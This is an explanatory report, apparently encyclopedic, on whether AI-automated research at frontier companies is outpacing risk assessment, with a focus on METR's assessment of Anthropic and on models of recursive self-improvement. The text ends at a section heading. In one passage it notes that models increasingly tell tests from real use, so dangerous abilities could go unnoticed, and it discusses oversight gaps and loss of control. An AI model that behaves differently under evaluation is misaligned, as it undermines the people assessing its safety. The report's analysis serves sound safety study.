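# AI Systems That Improve Faster Than Their Risks Can Be Assessed, and the International Response

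## What it means for AI to improve faster than its risks can be assessed

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now give a growing share of that work to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and sometimes propose the next experiment. Assessing the risks of a new system is slower because people have to choose which harms to look for, design tests, debate the results and decide how to respond. Many researchers, and during 2026 a number of governments, have come to worry that AI systems will improve faster than people can assess their risks.

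The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to repairing software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the few companies that make frontier models.

### How companies build a frontier model

The core of a frontier model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little so that the model makes fewer mistakes on examples.

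The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It therefore uses a great deal of compute, or computing power, which depends on the number and type of chips and how long they run.

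Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

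They then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer where it can run code. With the right software, a model can work as an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses when answering. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and more steps often improve results on hard problems. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data, but that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during answering. This complicates risk assessment, because a test that allows few tools and little compute may understate what the same model can do with more of both.

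Most deployed models do not keep learning from their conversations, though people often assume they do. Training changes a model's weights, which then normally stay fixed during use. The model can draw on the current conversation, look things up, or read saved notes, but none of this alters the weights. Developers do update models after release, often with more fine-tuning, and Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities accumulating "across successive training rounds".

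"AI is learning faster" mainly means that better versions arrive sooner and that agents work faster than people. Fixed weights help assessors because they give them a definite model to test. But the results apply to that model, and the next round of training produces a different one.

### Three meanings of "faster"

In July 2026 the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the science and security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called AI a technology "developing faster than humans can comprehend", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. His remark can be read as at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

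One claim is that an AI agent finishes a job sooner than a person would. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's model, which isolated the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. The company chose this case and made the estimate itself, but the example gives an idea of the difference in speed.

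Working speed becomes a safety problem when people have to check the work. Suppose human review takes a fifth of the time on a project, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The whole project then takes 28% as long, a speedup of about 3.6 times, and the unchanged review fills roughly 70% of the schedule. The parts of a process that do not speed up come to limit the whole, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported this effect when human code review became a new bottleneck. Anyone who wants to go faster still will be tempted to shorten the review or give it to another AI system.

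A different claim is that new generations of AI arrive before assessors have finished with the old ones. Suppose a company produces a new model every three months and a full assessment takes four. If a separate team assesses each model, every report comes out one month after the next model has arrived. If one team does all the assessments in sequence, the delay starts at one month and grows by another month with each model. Hiring a second team stops the delay from growing, but only a shorter assessment or a longer interval between models removes it.

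Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the general relation in symbols. They write C_AI(t) for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. The authors are careful about how little follows from this. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and cannot be used for measurement. A widening gap may be tolerable for a time if the safeguards began with a wide margin, and a gap that is not growing may already be unsafe. Knowing which process is faster is therefore only part of what a decision-maker needs. The starting point matters too.

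The last claim is that AI spreads through society faster than laws, professions and public services can adapt. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that adoption had been faster than for the personal computer. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Evidence about AI's effects is accumulating more slowly than its use is growing. Bengio and colleagues call the result the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in the wrong rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence.

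Some institutions are slow for reasons that more intelligence cannot remove. As Anthropic noted, an AI system cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or hold an election before the constitution allows it.

These problems need different remedies. A pause in training new models would give assessors time to evaluate existing models before new ones replace them. However, agents already in use would still work faster than their reviewers, and ministries would still be writing rules for products their citizens had adopted a year earlier. Anthropic expects that the world would change in major ways even if model capabilities stayed at their mid-2026 level.

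### Assessing the risk of a model

A risk assessment is the whole process of deciding how dangerous a system is. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and serves as one input to that process. In outline, assessors:

1. build a threat model, an account of how the system could cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction;
2. run evaluations for the abilities and tendencies that the threat model makes relevant;
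3. interpret the results, including how far they apply outside the test;
4. have outsiders review the evidence and the reasoning;
5. decide whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop.

The decision often depends on a capability threshold, which is a level of ability set in advance that triggers a duty such as stronger safeguards or a halt.

Automation may make testing much faster, but speed does not solve the harder problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. This is the difference between a system's test results and its behavior, or the harm it can do, in real use. Tests cover narrow tasks, and some models have been trained on the questions. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

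A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. The figures come mainly from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 4.6 can manage 12-hour tasks. On METR's usual measure, that means it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The model may need far less time than that, and most employers would expect a much higher success rate from unsupervised work.

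The timing of an assessment matters as much as its content. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before any public release. In a chart of its engineers' output, Anthropic marked the start of internal access to its model Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. If a new model is helping to build its successor between those two dates, an assessment timed for the public release comes late. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders also know especially little about internal deployment.

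### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

Automated AI research means AI doing parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a stronger idea, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones, with little or no human involvement.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes improving a product of research from improving the research process. An agent that makes a training program run faster has improved a product, but the research process is no more efficient than before. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), agents improve the research process itself. If an agent finds a better way for research agents to choose experiments, and the next agents use it, the next round of research starts from a better method.

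In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means only that the process feeds back into itself, not that a machine has a self or wants to improve. Not every kind of self-improvement amounts to RSI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which maps 1,250 recent papers, finds the term "self-improvement" used for a model that revises its own answer, which is useful but quite limited. It also finds the term used for training on model-generated data, for agents that rewrite their own code, and for systems that conduct AI research autonomously.

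Current systems have not reached full RSI. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet". It said Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. In mid-November, Salvaggio (2026) wrote in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that nobody had suggested existing models possess full RSI. He doubts that they are close, and cites an experiment from the summer in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers that were not yet published, and had the human researchers grade the agents' attempts. The agents coped with the engineering but were poor at using feedback and at recognising that an approach had failed and they should start again.

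That is good evidence of a weakness at the time of the test, but AI can change a lot in a few months. The test also doesn't show how much the weakness matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If so, development could accelerate a great deal while people still choose the direction. But if progress is limited by a shortage of good choices of direction, cheap experiments will help much less.

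People may lose track of how AI systems are being built even if those systems fall well short of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether the ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as the research speeds up. They think existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not answer that question. The oversight gap is the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

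Loose use of these terms has already reached policy. In September 2026, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" (RSI). Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Under Anthropic's definition, RSI does not exist yet, so there is nothing to limit. The demand makes sense if it covers the partly automated research that companies do now, or the steps that lead from there to RSI. Those would be different rules with different drawbacks, so anyone drafting a limit has to specify which one they mean.

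### From Good's argument to the statements of 2026

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

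Good believed that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

His argument shows that a better designer could produce a better design, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If each step is harder than the last, the explosion could be slow or stop. He also starts with a machine that is better than people at everything, whereas the present concern arises even if systems are only very good at AI research.

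Salvaggio recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and the idea of a "seed AI", a first system able to start the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He gave particular attention to how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, since that determines how much time people have to respond.

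In 2026 a decades-old debate about hypothetical machines became one about what particular companies were doing. In July, following Anthropic's June essay, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that there was "a real risk" that capability development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to slow down because safety work was falling behind, according to the Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026). Later that month heads of state and government raised the same concern in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*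 (2026). Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that AI pioneers and executives were warning of an "intelligence explosion", the phrase Good had used.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think Anthropic's essay was "a genuine call to slow down". Stokel-Walker also noted that the essay appeared days after the company had confidentially filed for a public share sale. A company about to sell shares has reason to make its technology sound momentous. This does not show that its claims are false, but it is a good reason to have outsiders measure what it claims.

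We need to establish whether AI is improving faster than people can assess its risks, by how much, and what companies and governments can do about the difference.

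## Measuring how fast AI is improving and how much of the work AI does

Test scores are public, so anyone can estimate how quickly released models are improving, but it is much harder to find out how much of that improvement comes from AI doing the research. The research happens inside a few companies, and until the autumn of 2026 nearly all the evidence about AI's share of it came from the companies themselves. The available measures range from public test scores, which are only indirect evidence of that share, to an outside assessment that used one company's internal data.

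### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model is given the code of a real program and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the program's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

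Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish a good model from a better one. Scores then level off even if models are improving as fast as ever, so anyone measuring progress has to keep moving to harder tests and find a way to link the old scores to the new ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale, so analysts can compare how many points models gained per year in different periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A new training method can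 therefore speed up capability gains, so acceleration alone does not show that AI is speeding up research.

The estimated size of an acceleration also depends on when the analyst thinks it began. When Anthropic scored its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times as fast) if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5. If the change came one model later, with Opus 4.6, the same data showed growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.3 times as fast). So few models came after the break that one strong release could almost determine the estimated growth rate after it.

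The estimated pace of improvement also depends on which models are included. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes about half the time. Its advantage is that people understand the unit. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

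METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In 2026 it added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, puts it at tenfold a year. Anthropic's figure of one doubling every four months is equivalent to eightfold growth a year.

The individual estimates are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. The best models also now complete nearly everything in the test. For Mythos Preview,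 METR could only report a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

Forecasters can also underestimate progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had come out, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

### Code written by AI

Time horizons measure what a model could do for a research team. The easiest way to measure how much it actually does is to count code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining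 lines. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The 80% figure does not measure Claude's share of the engineering, because it includes every line Claude wrote, even when an engineer worked out what to change, gave Claude the job and checked the result.

Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years to 2024. The company says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

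So what does eight times the code imply for the speed of research? Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work this out in a July 2026 note, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest on things like thinking, writing and planning experiments, and that AI helps only with the coding. A standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives

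U = M^β,

where M is the growth in code output, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and U is the growth in a researcher's total useful output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The assumption that researchers spent half their time coding is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. It strongly affects the result, since the same formula would give 1.9 if the share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

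Much less depends on how easily code can stand in for other work, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else. When it is high, researchers can make up for less thinking with more code. Kwa worked out what each case would have to look like for code output to have grown eightfold:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in a researcher's output |
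|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other tasks, researchers move their time to those tasks, and AI must have made coding enormously faster for output to reach eight times its old level. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The gain is about the same in both cases, partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity almost cancels when output has grown by a factor near 7.4 (the square of the constant *e*), which is close to eight.

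When Kwa allowed for AI helping more with routine code than with important code, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The most damaging objection is that AI may simply write longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the gain for researchers drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that padding explains much of the recent growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, by which time AI was already writing most of it.

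Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa has seen colleagues build web pages and diagrams that nobody would have made by hand. Anthropic gives a more useful example. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the estimate does not measure time saved. A commenter on Kwa's note similarly reported that in product development, easier coding let people test more ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

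The model also assumes that researchers spend their time on whatever helps research most, but they may write more code because it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes researchers about 2.5 times as fast. AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested that progress varies roughly as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. On his formula, with compute unchanged, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast produce progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling progress would take a speed-up of 3.5. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling in its overall pace. Eight times the code therefore probably means less than twice the progress, and nearer 1.5 times if the code is padded.

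### Staff estimates of their own speed

Another approach is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

If Greenblatt's formula is even roughly right, researchers working four times as fast would have made overall progress about 2.1 times as fast, which conflicts with Anthropic's denial at the time that progress had doubled in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company exactly what the question had been, how long people had spent answering it, and what its leaders believed the figure was.

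People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result is nearly two years old and concerns much weaker models, so it can't be applied directly to 2026. METR tried to repeat the trial, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who had several agents running at once. Kwa adds that developers had come to like AI too much for a randomised trial to work. METR believes that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

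METR has since gone back to surveys, which it describes as flawed but cheap (METR, 2026). Its 2026 survey asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The two can differ, since someone who does unimportant tasks faster gains speed but little value. Kwa reports that the average answer was around 2x.

Anthropic's staff figures rise over time, but they don't establish a trend because they come from different groups answering different questions. A thread by the LessWrong user wunan quotes a median of 2x among heavy users in November 2025, with a mean above 3x, which suggests that a few people gave very large numbers. The figure for March 2026 was 4x, and by November staff were informally reporting about 12x, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR (2026) also found that an Anthropic staff survey from early 2026 provided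 little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and had coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

### Tests of research skill

A controlled test avoids the problem of self-report. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same kind of task. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

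As Anthropic says, the 52-fold speed-up does not represent a speed-up of real training. How much a program can be sped up depends on how slow it was to begin with, and the companies have presumably already removed most of the inefficiency from their own training code. The comparison between models is more informative. It shows rapid improvement at a task in which someone else has set the goal and running time determines the score.

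Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic reviewed its researchers' sessions with Claude on open-ended problems and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

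The researcher is known to have chosen badly at each of these moments. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If good moves outnumber bad ones by four to one, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 29% of the time, which would make it useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher. Nobody has published the real ratio. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still informative, although Claude models both proposed the moves and judged them.

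### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic collected all the company figures cited so far, chose which to publish and sometimes had its own model do the grading, which weakens them as evidence. In August 2026 it let outsiders make their own assessment. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have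 unrestricted access to the company's systems or to its unreleased models.

Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers internal models as well as released ones. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

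- AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Under other reasonable choices of analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, it is 1.4.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for noise in the scores but assumes one way of doing the analysis. The wider range includes results from other ways of doing it, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. A policymaker who relies only on the confidence interval will be more confident than the evidence allows.

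METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are, in which case the comparison misses some real progress.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR won the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would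 be ideal.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On this simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR called the judgement substantially uncertain, and the reasons for it are redacted.

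It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up when it began in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced that training. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Progress at both companies looks roughly steady before and after each speed-up. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

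This would also help explain the 1.4, since the baseline in the figures for all developers already included OpenAI's acceleration. It doesn't rule out METR's view that AI explains why progress is still fast, whatever started it. But the public can't see the evidence that would settle the question.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the compute researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute so that they aren't left waiting. Once he counts the increase, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. He inferred this from incentives and a model, without measuring what Anthropic bought. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers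 faster, then how much credit goes to the chips and how much to AI is partly an accounting choice.

The 80% can be checked against the earlier estimates of researchers' speed. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, works backwards from a doubling of progress. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. AI researchers speed up only the methods, so for progress to double, the methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must have sped up four to nine times, the square of the speedup in methods. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. She calls this very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12x that staff report.

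This figure is much higher than Kwa's 2.5. Kwa's covers only coding agents, and only up to the middle of the year, so some of the gap may come from real improvement since then or from help with tasks other than coding. These are unlikely to explain all of it. We would expect the remaining gap if something besides AI, such as more compute for experiments or a better training method, had caused part of the progress. The public evidence supports the claim that AI is a substantial cause, but putting its share at 80% is an informed guess.

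### Company figures before a share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout this period. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the sale could be the largest ever. A sceptic can fairly say that a company in that position might be expected to publish an essay full of large multiples whether or not much had changed.

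Anthropic's claims deserve some discount, particularly the striking anecdotes and the results that Claude graded itself. But Anthropic also has a reason to report a figure under two, because its own safety policy counts a doubling of progress due to AI as crossing a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

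Informed outsiders had also been guessing low. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's access partly answers the sceptic, because people who do not work for Anthropic saw internal data and ended up believing that the acceleration was real. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

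Access to Anthropic reveals little about other companies. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also does not establish how much better the models have become at messier work, and Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching saturation. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the assessment does not show whether safety work's share was growing or shrinking as capabilities improved faster.

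## Judging whether AI-driven research would keep accelerating

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Progress could keep accelerating from there as each generation of AI builds a better one, or the speedup could happen only once, after which progress would hold at the new pace or slow down again. Assessors could prepare for a steady doubled pace by doubling their staff, but they could not hire fast enough if the pace kept doubling.

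### The feedback loop

If a company improves its software so that its AI needs less computing power, it can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software further. But nobody can make the same discovery twice, and people usually make the easy ones early, which makes further improvement harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI developers can't repeat, which are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

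Researchers usually put these two forces into an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in general in 1995:

g = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given stock of chips, and g is the growth rate of A. E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

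Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A then doubles the AI workforce, so E grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

With β at 1, each doubling of A takes about 0.87 times as long as the last if λ is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long if λ is 0.8. These differences compound, so if the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 5.8 years with λ at 1.2, ten years with λ at 1, and 20 years with λ at 0.8.

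With λ at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. No real chip could achieve that, so the model can only describe the period before some physical limit is reached. Economists also tend to assume that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In practice, acceleration therefore requires β to be below 1. Setting β at 1 only simplifies the arithmetic.

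Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or staff. I. J. Good could treat the explosion as certain in 1965 because his argument did not include β, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### Estimates of the ratio

The outcome in this model depends on the ratio of λ to β, often written r. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it to ask what would happen once AI had automated all of AI research. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models gave a substantial probability that r is above 1. It also argued that those estimates rest on weak data and unsuitable models.

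To estimate r, a researcher needs to know how fast software efficiency has grown and how much effort produced that growth. Companies publish little about either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and efficiency may have improved at quite a different rate for frontier models. According to Tadepalli, published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

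Tadepalli also objects to measuring research effort as one quantity. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r into one part for efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform) and another for capability (how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only people can do). Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which holds up research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

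His central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency progress. The simulations also leave out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, and including one would probably lower the percentage.

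Cunningham and colleagues expressed the threshold in more practical units, calculating that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They used engineers' reports of their own speed to estimate that the actual gain had been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and thought it was rising. They published in September, before METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from the assessment that each gain in capability had added much more research labour than he had expected. The 9% estimate is therefore probably out of date, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the true figure has passed 15%.

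### Compute for experiments

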